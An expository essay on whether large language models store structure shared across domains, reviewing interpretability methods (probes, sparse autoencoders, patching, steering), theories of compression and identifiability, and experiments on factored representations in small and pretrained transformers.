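# Whether compressed representations in large language models reveal structure shared across domains

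## What the claim says and what would count for or against it

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Training adjusts the network's weights (billions of numbers that set how strongly each part affects the next) until the network gives high probability to the words that actually follow. The same weights have to work for organic chemistry, case law, French and Python. Some researchers conclude that such a network stores what these subjects have in common only once, as separable parts, and that people who could read those parts would learn about the world as well as the network.

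Suppose a model correctly completes the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. It might have learned three unrelated associations, from "small" to "large", from "petit" to "grand" and from "小" to "大". Or it might convert each adjective into one internal concept of smallness, apply one operation that yields opposites, and then put the result into the right language. Both methods give the same answers, so the answers alone can't show which one the model uses. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal workings of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it mostly uses the shared concept and operation, with some parts specific to each language.

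The best-known advocate of the broad claim is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. In an interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton argued that a model has far fewer connections than a brain but holds far more knowledge, and that "to compress information, you need to see analogies between different things". As an example, he said that GPT-4, when asked why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, answered that both are chain reactions. This answer is suggestive, but GPT-4 could have worked out the comparison in response to the question, without having stored the two things together beforehand.

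### From words to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table then replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers (4,096 of them in some of Meta's Llama models). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention block brings in information from earlier positions, which is how the position after "is" comes to hold anything about "small". Its feed-forward block then transforms whatever has arrived at that one position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update, leaving out a rescaling step, as

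x_next = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x)).

After the last layer, the network uses the final vector to score every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The network's representation of an input at a given layer is the pattern of numbers that the input produces at that layer.

Training arranges these vectors so that their positions reflect how people use the words. The vector for "Tuesday", for example, lies close to the one for "Wednesday" and far from the one for "although", as Hinton says in a talk that Robert Wright quotes in Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI’s Emerging Power*. Differences between vectors can carry meaning too. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", a standard example that *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats.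 The step from "man" to "woman" is a direction, meaning a line in the space along which some property of the input varies. A feature is a property that the model encodes, usually as a direction. The further a representation extends along that direction, the stronger the property.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but it fits far more if the directions may overlap slightly. Eric Drexler calculates in AI Prospects' *LLMs and Beyond* (2025) that it can hold more than 10^20 vectors with no two less than about 81 degrees apart. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. It causes interference, because each active feature adds a small false signal to the readings of all the others. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the false signal is typically 1/64 of the true one. With 100 features active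 at once, the errors add up to roughly 0.16 of a true signal, and with 4,096 active they equal it. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at any moment. It also explains why inspecting single neurons is a poor way to understand a network, because one neuron takes part in many directions and responds to unrelated things.

### Reading a representation and changing it

A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from a model's representations. To look for grammatical tense, they would label a few thousand sentences as past or present, run them through the model and save the vectors at one layer. They would then train the probe to predict the labels from the vectors and test it on new sentences. The model's weights stay fixed. High accuracy shows that tense can be recovered from the vectors, but not that the model uses that information.

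Probes find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites a representation x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. An encoder computes a strength a_j for each entry, nearly all of them zero; a decoder adds up the entries in those strengths to give a reconstruction x̂; and training minimises

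‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|a_j|,

where the first term penalises a bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Ordinary autoencoders squeeze data through a narrow middle layer. Here the middle is wider than the input, typically 16 to 128 times wider according to Zhang and colleagues, which for a 4,096-number vector means between about 65,000 and 524,000 dictionary entries. People then name an entry by looking at the texts that activate it, and the names can be wrong. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes the hazard: the two words share four letters and no meaning.

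Researchers have to alter part of a model to learn whether the model relies on it. Activation patching replaces an internal state with the one from another input, to see whether the output changes as predicted. Zhang and colleagues describe a version in which researchers scramble the words "Space Needle" in a prompt about the tower's location, so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". They then copy in states from an undisturbed run, one layer and position at a time, to see which ones restore the answer. Ablation removes a component or direction to see what the model can no longer do. Steering adds a direction to the internal state to change behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues steered Claude 3.5 Haiku at the end of the first line of rhyming couplets, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" that they had found in other poems. Across 25 poems, the next line ended in the word whose feature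 had been added 70% of the time.

A circuit is the set of components that together carry out a particular computation. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling every connection outside it and checking that the output stays the same. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats probes as useful clues that do not by themselves explain a mechanism, and patching, ablation and steering as ways to test an explanation. That seems right, but an intervention can push a network into a state that no real text would produce, and its behavior there may reveal little about how it normally works.

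### Three meanings of "compressed"

Arguments for shared structure usually start from the observation that language models compress their training data. "Compress" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they support different conclusions.

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. A token to which the model gave probability p takes −log2 p bits to encode, so a continuation with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a continuation with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The sum of these bits is the length of the file, and a decoder with the same model recovers every character. Training a model to predict better is therefore the same as training it to produce shorter files. But two models that assign the same probabilities compress equally well whatever their internal structure, for example whether they store one shared table of antonyms or three separate ones. Theorists who argue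 from description length also count the bits needed to describe the model itself, and sharing is an advantage only when those bits are included.

A network that represents everything in vectors of a few thousand numbers doesn't have to merge "small" with "petit" to save space, since by Drexler's figure 10^20 nearly perpendicular directions fit, enough for a separate one per language. The scarce resources are the number of features that can be active together and the number of weights, since the network needs weights to write each direction and more to read it. Hinton bases his argument on the number of connections, which are weights, so the width of the vectors doesn't affect it much.

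**Discarded detail.** A phone stores a photograph in about 3 megabytes where the raw pixels would take 25, in an example from Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*. The difference consists of information that the eye hardly misses and that nobody can get back. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that training a language model is compression of this kind. They use a measure called the information bottleneck. Write X for the input, Z for the representation, Y for the text that follows, and I(A;B) for the number of bits that A reveals about B. The best representation minimises

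I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z),

which rewards forgetting the input except where it helps to predict what comes next, with β setting the exchange rate between the two. In OLMo2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, information about the following text rose first during training; information about the input then shrank, and the model drew near to the theoretical optimum. Models below that size struggled to compress in the later stage. The measurement is coarse, since for most of the results a single token stands in for the whole context.

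Of the three meanings, discarded detail is closest to the claim about shared structure, because two inputs that call for the same continuation can share one representation without loss. But the antonym prompts call for different continuations, so even an ideal compressor must retain information about the language. Applying any reversible transformation to Z leaves both information terms unchanged. The bottleneck therefore determines how much a representation retains, but not whether its contents are in separate parts or mixed together.

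### Four claims in one

"Compressed representations reveal shared structure" runs together four statements, and each of them can be true while the next is false.

The weakest claim is sharing, meaning that the model uses the same representation for the same purpose in more than one domain. A domain is any body of material with its own subject or code, such as medicine, French or Python. Suppose the model has a single, indivisible internal item for "the opposite of small", which it uses for "small", "petit" and "小", and separate items for "the opposite of hot", "a synonym of small" and so on. All three languages share these items, but no part of any item stands for "opposite" alone. Covering a hundred adjectives and two operations would take 200 such items, whereas a model that represented adjectives and operations separately would use 102.

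Keeping them apart is factoring: independent aspects of the input occupy separate subspaces, and a researcher can change one at a time. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give a precise version. The usual assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a representation is a sum of one vector per concept. A plain sum cannot tell the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1, because the same three vectors add up to the same total in any order. Zhang and McCoy instead bind each content vector f to a vector r for its position, by multiplying every number in one with every number in the other, and add up the resulting grids:

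h = f₂⊗r_first + f₁⊗r_second + f₇⊗r_third.

Changing the middle number from 1 to 5 then shifts h by (f₅ − f₁)⊗r_second, whatever the other two numbers are. The researchers fitted this form, followed by a linear map, to small networks that copied or reversed six-number sequences. When they replaced the real vectors with the fitted ones, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For three large language models given sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", the fit accounted for somewhat over 60% of the variation. It captured a fair amount of structure but left a good deal unexplained, and the researchers had chosen both the sentences and the roles.

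A model may have a factored representation without using it. When it completes "The opposite of small is" with "large", for example, it could encode smallness and language in separate subspaces at the position after "is", yet get the answer from a memorised link between the whole phrase and "large". A probe would find both subspaces, but removing them would not change the answer. Claiming that the model uses the representation therefore requires separate evidence, and only interventions test this directly.

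The most ambitious claim is correspondence, that the structure matches something in the world. Hinton gives a good counterexample, though he was making a different point. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he told Yascha Mounk that most men in our culture find "all dogs are male and all cats are female" less absurd than the reverse. A model trained on what such people write could well acquire one male–female direction that applies to both people and pets, keep it separate from size and species, and use it to choose a pronoun for a cat. The structure would then meet the criteria of sharing, factoring and use, but it would reflect the writers' associations rather than the actual sex of cats, about half of which are male.

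(The dependence doesn't run strictly the other way either. A model could hold three accurate accounts of the same facts, one per language, and share nothing.)

### What would count as evidence

The natural test for sharing is whether a probe works in a domain it wasn't trained on. For example, a probe trained on English and French can be applied unchanged to Chinese. A causal swap between domains is a more demanding test. Researchers can take the internal state for "hot" from an English prompt, substitute it for the state for "petit" in a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit", and check whether the model now answers "froid". If it does, that is evidence that the two languages share a representation and that the model uses it.

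Both tests need controls. English and French share an alphabet and many words, so a probe that transfers between them may have learned spelling. Two unrelated paragraphs activate some of the same features because both contain commas and nouns. A flexible enough probe can also fit arbitrary labels, so careful researchers train a second probe on shuffled labels for comparison. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a useful requirement by testing both whether models use common circuitry where two languages form words and sentences by the same process, and whether they use different circuitry where the processes differ. If a method reported sharing in both cases, the result would reflect the method rather than the model.

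| Part of the claim | Would support it | Would refute or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing**: one representation serves several domains | A probe works on a domain absent from its training; a state copied from one domain does the same job in another | Separate mechanisms lie behind equal behaviour, so that ablating the English one leaves French intact; the overlap vanishes once controls remove common words and spelling |
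| **Factoring**: independent aspects can change one at a time | Editing the operation leaves the adjective and the language as they were, even in new combinations | Each combination needs its own edit; changing one aspect disturbs the others |
| **Use**: the model relies on it | A swap changes the output in the way researchers predicted beforehand; ablation removes the ability | A probe reads the property well, yet ablation changes nothing; a random direction of equal size has the same effect |
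| **Correspondence**: it matches structure in the world | The structure agrees with independent measurements and gives correct predictions for new cases | The structure follows habits of writing where those depart from the facts |

The entries are not equally strong evidence. A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or made too small a change. A failed ablation is ambiguous because the network may have a second route to the same answer. Correspondence is the hardest of the four to test, because no experiment on the network alone can establish it; somebody has to measure the world separately. Agreement between models can't replace that measurement, since models that learned from much the same text could agree on something false. This is a problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which relies on such agreement to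 support its claim that separately trained models converge on one picture of reality.

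## What theory says about compression and shared factors

Hinton's remark about compost heaps and atom bombs has a formal counterpart in the theory of description length. There the cost of a text includes the bits that describe the model, so the total is

L(model) + L(text given model).

Better prediction shortens only the second term. The best model is the one with the smallest total. (This is a version of Occam's razor, and Conklin and colleagues cite researchers who used it to choose between models as early as 1968.)

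Chain reactions occur in domains such as nuclear physics, composting, epidemics and bank runs. In each, one event sets off several more of the same kind, and the total grows exponentially until something runs out. If this rule and its consequences take R bits to store, storing them separately in K domains takes KR bits. Storing them once takes R + KM bits, where M is the number of bits each domain needs to specify what multiplies there and what eventually stops it. With the invented figures R = 10,000, K = 4 and M = 2,000, sharing takes 18,000 bits and separate storage takes 40,000. If M is 9,000 instead, sharing takes 46,000 bits, which is more than separate storage. The two are equal when M = R(1 − 1/K), which is 7,500 bits for four domains and 5,000 for two. Sharing therefore tends to take fewer bits when a long rule recurs in many domains, and separate storage when the domains are only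 loosely alike and each needs a lot of adjustment.

These sums assume that both versions predict the text equally well. In the first case, sharing saves 22,000 bits. If the shared rule fits slightly worse and adds 0.001 bits per token, the extra bits cancel that saving after 22 million tokens, and language models train on trillions. In a domain with little text, a rule borrowed from elsewhere may instead predict better than one learned from a handful of documents.

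A more serious gap is that gradient training need not find the shortest code. Ordinary training minimises the prediction term. A network with seven billion weights takes up the same space on disk whether it stores the chain reaction once or four times, and the training objective doesn't penalise the duplicates. Many training recipes also penalise large weights, but that penalty is only loosely related to code length. Limited capacity creates some pressure to share, since weights that hold a duplicate can't hold something else. But training proceeds by small steps, each chosen to reduce the current error. If a network has learned to predict text about bombs and text about compost separately, there may be no series of small improvements that would merge the two.

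Trained networks often fail to learn the general rule. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) collects examples of language networks that do much worse when familiar words appear in new contexts or longer sentences, and of image classifiers that have difficulty recognising horses that aren't on grass. The horse example is also a problem for the description-length argument. "Grass means horse" is a very short rule that fits most of the training photographs, so even a perfect search for short codes might have kept it.

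### Why good prediction does not fix the factors

Suppose that training does find a compact code with a few separate parts. They still need not be the parts that produced the data. Consider pictures of a disc whose size z₁ and brightness z₂, measured as deviations from their averages, vary independently and follow the same Gaussian bell curve. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities,

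u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,

and these are again independent Gaussians with the same spread. One model could generate the pictures from size and brightness, and another from "large and bright" and "large but dim". Both would give every picture exactly the same probability, so no amount of further pictures could decide between them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this also happens with non-Gaussian distributions. Any two or more independent factors with a joint density can be recombined in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one while the distribution stays the same. A method given only the data therefore can't recover the original factors unless it has inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that happen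 to suit the data.

They also trained more than 12,000 image models on seven data sets, using six methods designed to separate factors. The random seed and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without labels for the true factors. They note that the theorem covers arbitrary data, while real data may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit.

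### How far two equal predictors must agree

A language model has more to go on than a collection of pictures, because each context comes with a next token, which acts as a kind of label. Write f(x) for the final vector that context x produces and g(y) for the vector that the output layer holds for token y. The model's probabilities are

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)).

Replacing f(x) with A f(x) and g(y) with A⁻ᵀ g(y), for any invertible matrix A, leaves all their dot products unchanged. For example, we can double the first coordinate of f if we halve the first coordinate of g. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) uses the freedom to choose A to put contexts and tokens into a common space.

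*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem from earlier work: if two models have vectors with the same number of dimensions and give exactly the same probabilities everywhere, and the vectors of one model span its whole space, then their representations f and f′ can differ only by an invertible linear map, f = A f′. GPT-2 easily meets the spanning condition, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

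This is a fairly strong reply to the rotation problem. A linear map keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. If tense and language occupy separate subspaces in one model, they also do in the other, though the subspaces may no longer be at right angles. But the theorem does not establish whether they are separate in either model.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, dropped the requirements that the vectors fill the space and that both models have the same number of dimensions. Without these requirements, only the part of each vector that affects the output must correspond between the models. Some linear properties still hold in all models with the same output or in none. One example is whether a flat boundary separates the texts after which "Is the text written in English?" gets a "yes" from those after which it gets a "no". Parallelograms of the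 king–queen kind are not generally preserved, and can be distorted in a second model that makes identical predictions. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that an optimal next-token predictor can still drift in directions that its output layer ignores.

Real models never match exactly, and the guarantee does not extend to approximate matches. Nielsen and colleagues measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra code length from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. They constructed pairs of models whose divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as they lengthened the token vectors from 3 to 18. The best linear match between the two sets of representations stayed at about 0.001, where 1 is perfect. The divergence falls because both models become almost certain of the same answer. How they divide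 the tiny remaining probability hardly affects the divergence, but it reflects which representations are neighbours, and these differ between the two models.

Something similar happened with trained image classifiers. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses, although the two runs had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18). This example is weaker than the theorem because the two classifiers made different predictions, with a divergence of about 1.1, and because the researchers had restricted the representations to two dimensions, where a cluster on a ring has room for only two neighbours.

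Nielsen and colleagues also found a stricter distance ε, based on log-probabilities, and models that are close by this distance must have similar representations. Their dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions, so for vectors of 4,096 numbers the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/8,192. In experiments on synthetic data, however, wider networks were closer to one another on both measures.

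Other theorists recover the factors themselves by assuming more about how text is generated. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes that hidden concepts generate the text and that context almost completely determines those concepts. Under further conditions, a model's representations are then linearly related to the log-probabilities of the concepts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) assumes a hierarchy in which concepts select other concepts, and proves that the distribution of the text then determines each concept up to a renaming of its values. These theorems show that recovery is possible in principle, but they apply to real models only to the extent that the assumed process matches the one that generated the training text, and nobody knows that process for text crawled from the web.

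The results on f also apply only to the final vector. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending them to earlier layers as an open problem. Earlier layers matter here because a concept that several languages share has to arise before the model puts its answer into one of them.

### What happens when researchers measure compression

Conklin gives an informal reason to expect lossy compression to produce shared structure, which is that a format that must discard detail will place things close together when they serve the same function. Conklin and colleagues tested a consequence of this on 47 open models from six families. They rescaled each representation to unit length, recorded how close it lay to a set of random reference points, and used the resulting distribution to estimate I(X;Z), the information the representations carry about the input, and I(Y;Z), the information they carry about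 the following text. The ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) approaches 1 as a model approaches their bound on compression, which is simpler and looser than the true optimum.

| Quantity, measured on general web text or preference data | Rank correlation with average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the following text | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of the second to the first | 0.52 |
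| Information about which answers people prefer | 0.76 |

Models that discard more of the input, relative to what they predict, tend to be better. Correlations across existing models can't establish that compression causes this, and the table suggests that which information a model keeps matters at least as much as how much it compresses. Most of the information the method found concerned the last one to four tokens. If a model represents compost heaps and atom bombs similarly, little of that similarity would show up in so short a window. Conklin and colleagues also mention earlier studies of simple networks. In some, the compression phase depended on the type of artificial neuron, and in others, networks generalised without compressing.

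Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked at concepts more directly. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from 1970s psychology experiments and grouped the items by their vectors in more than 40 language models. In each model's best layer, the groups matched the human categories at about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models did much worse at typicality, people's sense that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. For most models, the rank correlation between human typicality ratings and the similarity of the item's vector to its category name's vector was below 0.2.

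To compare efficiency, they scored each grouping C of the items X by

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group),

with β = 1 and lower scores better. The first term counts how many bits the group reveals about the item: with 1,024 items in 32 equal groups, it is 5 of the 10 bits needed to single one out. The models' groups scored lower than the human categories throughout, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical compactness where people keep "inefficient" but useful distinctions.

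That conclusion seems too strong. The distances are measured between the models' own vectors, and the clustering method, k-means, works by making those distances small, so human categories were bound to look inefficient by comparison. The scores also did not correlate significantly with performance on MMLU, a broad exam for language models (r = −0.20), whereas Conklin and colleagues found that compression went with better performance. The two results are compatible, because the first concerns how isolated words are grouped and the second concerns information in running text, but they show that findings about compression depend heavily on how "compressed" is defined.

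Shani and colleagues' comparison of older and newer models is more relevant to shared structure. Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that learn one fixed vector per word from the words that appear near it, matched the human categories about as well as many modern language models did.

### Circles and maps from word counts

Researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve, and that linear probes can read the coordinates of places from the models' representations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives all three results from simple counts of how often two words appear near each other.

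Models like Word2Vec approximately factorise a table whose entry for words i and j is log(P_ij / P_i P_j), where P_ij is the probability of finding the two together and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. The entry is zero if the words ignore each other and positive if they attract. For months, it depends almost entirely on the gap: January goes with February about as often, relative to chance, as June goes with July. Each row of the 12-by-12 table is then the previous row shifted by one place. Tables of this kind always break down into sine and cosine waves, so month m receives the coordinates

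a₁cos(2πm/12), a₁sin(2πm/12), a₂cos(4πm/12), a₂sin(4πm/12), …

If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the gap, the faster waves have smaller amplitudes, so the first two coordinates dominate and trace a circle. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and the faster waves appear as ripples in it. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest components vary slowly across the map, so a linear probe can recover latitude and longitude from a few of them. The predicted shapes agreed well with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of large language models.

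Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words, and 1,000-dimensional vectors still put the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.) The information comes from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach", which does the reverse. In their model, every seasonal word i has a peak time of year t_i, and its probability at time t is P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i)), where g peaks at zero. Averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two such words depend only on the difference between their peak times. With many seasonal words, deleting 144 entries barely changes the pattern. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

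This means that a circle of months, or a map recovered by a probe, is not evidence that a model reasons about calendars or geography, or that it needed a deep network to find the structure. The same mathematics should also produce a circle for the days of the week, but it doesn't require the two circles to lie in the same plane or a single mechanism to handle both, so it gives less support to shared structure across domains than it may seem to.

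The structure still reflects something real, because the symmetry in the counts comes from the seasons: people write about skiing when it is cold. Words from sport, weather and the calendar all have a place on the season coordinate, so in that sense it is already shared. But the explanation doesn't cover how a model uses the circle, for example to add months. It applies to fixed word vectors, whereas a language model can use context to identify "May" as a month, and its representations of the months then become more circular from layer to layer.

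### Roles and fillers

Coordinates such as season and latitude describe one thing at a time. A chain reaction is a relation between several things, and a factored code for relations has to record which thing does what. Zhang and McCoy propose a binding of contents (fillers) to positions (roles) that records this.

Their actor-and-chef sentences allowed 77 occupations in each of two positions and 5 verbs in a third, so storing whole sentences would take 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 items. Storing each pairing of a word with its position would take 159. Storing the words (fillers) and positions (roles) separately reduces this to 82 + 3 = 85 vectors.

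A filler can be read from such a code if the role vectors are linearly independent. Each role then has a vector u_j whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with the others, so multiplying the representation by u_j cancels every other term and returns the filler. As Zhang and McCoy point out, this operation is linear, so the account predicts that linear probes will succeed. It also predicts analogies. Subtracting the code for 3, 1, 0 from the code for 3, 5, 0 and adding the difference to the code for 2, 1, 7 should give the code for 2, 5, 7. In their small networks, the stored sequence nearest to the result was the correct one 99.2% of the time.

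There are competing accounts of the form representations take. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, model a representation as a sum of a few attribute directions plus noise. In this account, an object has the same attributes in every model, but their directions and strengths differ between models. Xiong treats a concept as the region where several attributes all exceed a threshold, so "bird of prey" is the overlap of "flies" and "hunts". Both approaches suit categories, but a list of attributes doesn't record who sees whom unless each pairing of a person with a role in the sentence has its own attribute.

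Roles can also explain the M bits needed for translation in the chain-reaction example. The shared rule would have a role for whatever multiplies, and the M bits would record that neutrons fill it in a bomb and heat fills it in a compost heap. Zhang and McCoy's evidence covers only places in a list or a sentence, and they chose the roles by hand, which is the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues showed to be unavoidable. A stricter test is to train a network on data whose factors the researchers chose, and see whether it separates those factors without help.

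## Experiments on small models trained on data of known structure

Researchers who write the program that generates a model's training data know the program's parts, so they can work out what an ideal predictor must keep track of and calculate the shape of that information before training the model. For a model trained on web text, they have no such calculation to compare against, so they can't tell whether the separate subspaces they find are the right ones or how many are missing.

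Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) did this in *Transformers learn factored representations* using hidden processes, which are small random machines that emit a symbol at each step while their internal state stays hidden.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

One of their examples, with its probabilities set to 1/2, is a machine with two states, A and B. In A it always emits 1, then moves to B half the time. In B it is equally likely to emit 0 and return to A or to emit 1 and stay. To predict the output, an observer needs only the current probability that the machine is in B. A 0 brings this probability to zero, and each 1 after that raises it, first to 1/2, then to 2/3, then to 3/4. Different histories that give the same probability lead to the same predictions for all later output.

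The list of these probabilities, one per hidden state, is the predictive vector η. Each new token x updates it by

η_new = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**),

where T(x) is a table giving, for each pair of states, the probability of moving from one to the other while emitting x. The division makes the entries add up to 1 again. Because of that constraint, a vector with d entries varies in only d − 1 dimensions.

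Now run two such machines side by side and merge their outputs, so that 00, 01, 10 and 11 become four unrelated tokens. There are four joint states (AA, AB, BA and BB), and a predictor that tracks all four probabilities needs three dimensions. This is the joint representation. If knowledge about one machine says nothing about the other, however, each joint probability is the product of two separate ones, and two numbers are enough. The factored representation gives each machine its own subspace, at right angles to the other's. For N processes with d₁, …, d_N entries, the two forms need

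joint: d₁ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions; factored: (d₁ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions.

The factored form loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that each token updates the beliefs about each process separately. The processes may still influence one another. For example, the second machine could switch rules according to what the first has just emitted, because the token reveals that output.

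Noise breaks the condition. Suppose a faulty channel replaces one token in five with a random one, and the first token to arrive is the one for 00. If each of the two machines is equally likely to start in A or B, they produce a genuine 00 one time in sixteen, so this token is as likely to be genuine as random (0.8 × 1/16 equals 0.2 × 1/4). If it is genuine, both machines are now in A. Otherwise, each is in A with probability 1/2. The probability that both are in A is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.625. An observer who keeps only the separate probabilities, 0.75 for each machine, would calculate 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, because the factored form cannot store the correlation between the machines.

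### Five processes in one stream of tokens

The main experiment combined five processes. Three of them each had three hidden states and emitted one of three symbols. The other two each emitted one of four symbols, and their output can be reproduced with a vector of three numbers but not with any finite set of ordinary hidden states. Each combination of five symbols became one token, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, and a start marker brought the vocabulary to 433. Under one numbering, token 347 stands for the symbols 2, 1, 2, 0, 3 and token 346 for 1, 1, 2, 0, 3. The network received these tokens as arbitrary labels, which did not indicate that the two shared four of their five symbols.

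With five three-dimensional processes, the joint form varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored form in 5 × 2 = 10. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer of width 120 on eight-token sequences with the ordinary next-token objective. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in the model's vectors. That number dropped below 10 early in training, then settled at 11. For an ideal joint representation, it would have been about 135, which is less than 242 because some dimensions vary much more than others.

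A network 120 numbers wide is too narrow to hold the joint form, so this result alone would show little about whether training tends to produce the factored form. Shai and colleagues also trained networks up to 480 numbers wide, which could hold the joint form, and these learned the factored form too.

Using few dimensions doesn't guarantee that the processes have separate subspaces, so they varied each process in turn while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which directions the network's vectors moved in. The dimensions of the five sets of directions added up to 14, and the pooled set had 12, so the sets shared very little. This count alone can't establish that the sets are at right angles, since two lines ten degrees apart also span two dimensions. A direct measure of the angles showed that overlap fell for all ten pairs of processes during training, though only in the two main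 directions of each process, the number the theory predicts.

The separation was already present in the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors. After training, the table had about 12 important dimensions. Three symbols form a triangle, which takes two dimensions, and four form a tetrahedron, which takes three. With three triangles and two tetrahedra, the expected total is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

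The transformer's output layer probably helps the model factor. It makes each token's probability proportional to exp(f·g), where f is the final vector and g is the token's vector. If both vectors split into five separate parts, the dot product is a sum of five terms and the probability is proportional to a product of five factors, which is how the probabilities of independent processes combine. Factoring therefore suits this architecture especially well when the data consist of independent parts, but it also appeared when each process changed its rules according to the output of the one before it. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence through a single running state, were also closer to the factored form than to the joint one, but less clearly. A simple recurrent network needed 10 dimensions at width 32 and about 16 at width 64.

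To add noise, Shai and colleagues replaced between 0.1% and 50% of tokens at random. At every noise level, the network's representation first shrank to roughly ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though this factored form now lost information. The representation then expanded, slightly when the noise was 5% or less and considerably at higher levels, and the network's predictions improved. Shai and colleagues describe the factored form as an attractor and infer that transformers have a built-in tendency towards it, which they call the factored world hypothesis.

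These experiments are good evidence that next-token training can find hidden factors without labels. This is consistent with the proof by Locatello and colleagues that data alone can't identify factors, because the architecture and the training method supply a bias, which here suited the data. Calling the factored form an "attractor" is a stronger claim, because it implies that networks have a special tendency to factor. Gradient descent usually learns first whatever reduces the error most, and the separate processes probably explain more of the next token than the correlations between them do. If so, a network would pass through the factored form on its way to a better one even without such a tendency.

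### Two clocks in pretrained models

In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) looked for similar geometry in ten language models that other organisations had trained on ordinary text. They made documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics, house and field, every four. A reader could keep two counts, the number of sentences since the last change of language and the number since the last change of topic.

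Each clock's plane passes through the averages of the model's vectors at the clock's three readings. A probe read the language clock with 90% accuracy, where chance is 33%. Removing the language plane and retraining the probe lowered this to 43%, eliminating 84% of the accuracy above chance. Removing the topic plane instead eliminated only 1.6%. The topic clock was much harder to read, at 49% accuracy, but showed the same pattern. Removing the topic plane eliminated 57% of the accuracy above chance, and removing the language plane eliminated 2.8%.

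The two clocks also combined approximately by addition. A sum of one contribution for each language reading and one for each topic reading explained 81% of the variation among the nine combined averages in new documents. But the planes were far from perpendicular. The smallest angle between them averaged 54 degrees, compared with 80 degrees for unrelated planes in the same space.

Some of the overlap may be shared structure. In a further test with six kinds of event, a single plane fitted to all six recovered 78.5% of the signal in the event-specific planes. The models seem to represent something like "time since the last change" in general, along with details of what changed. This is a small but direct sign that the same representation is both shared across events and partly factored.

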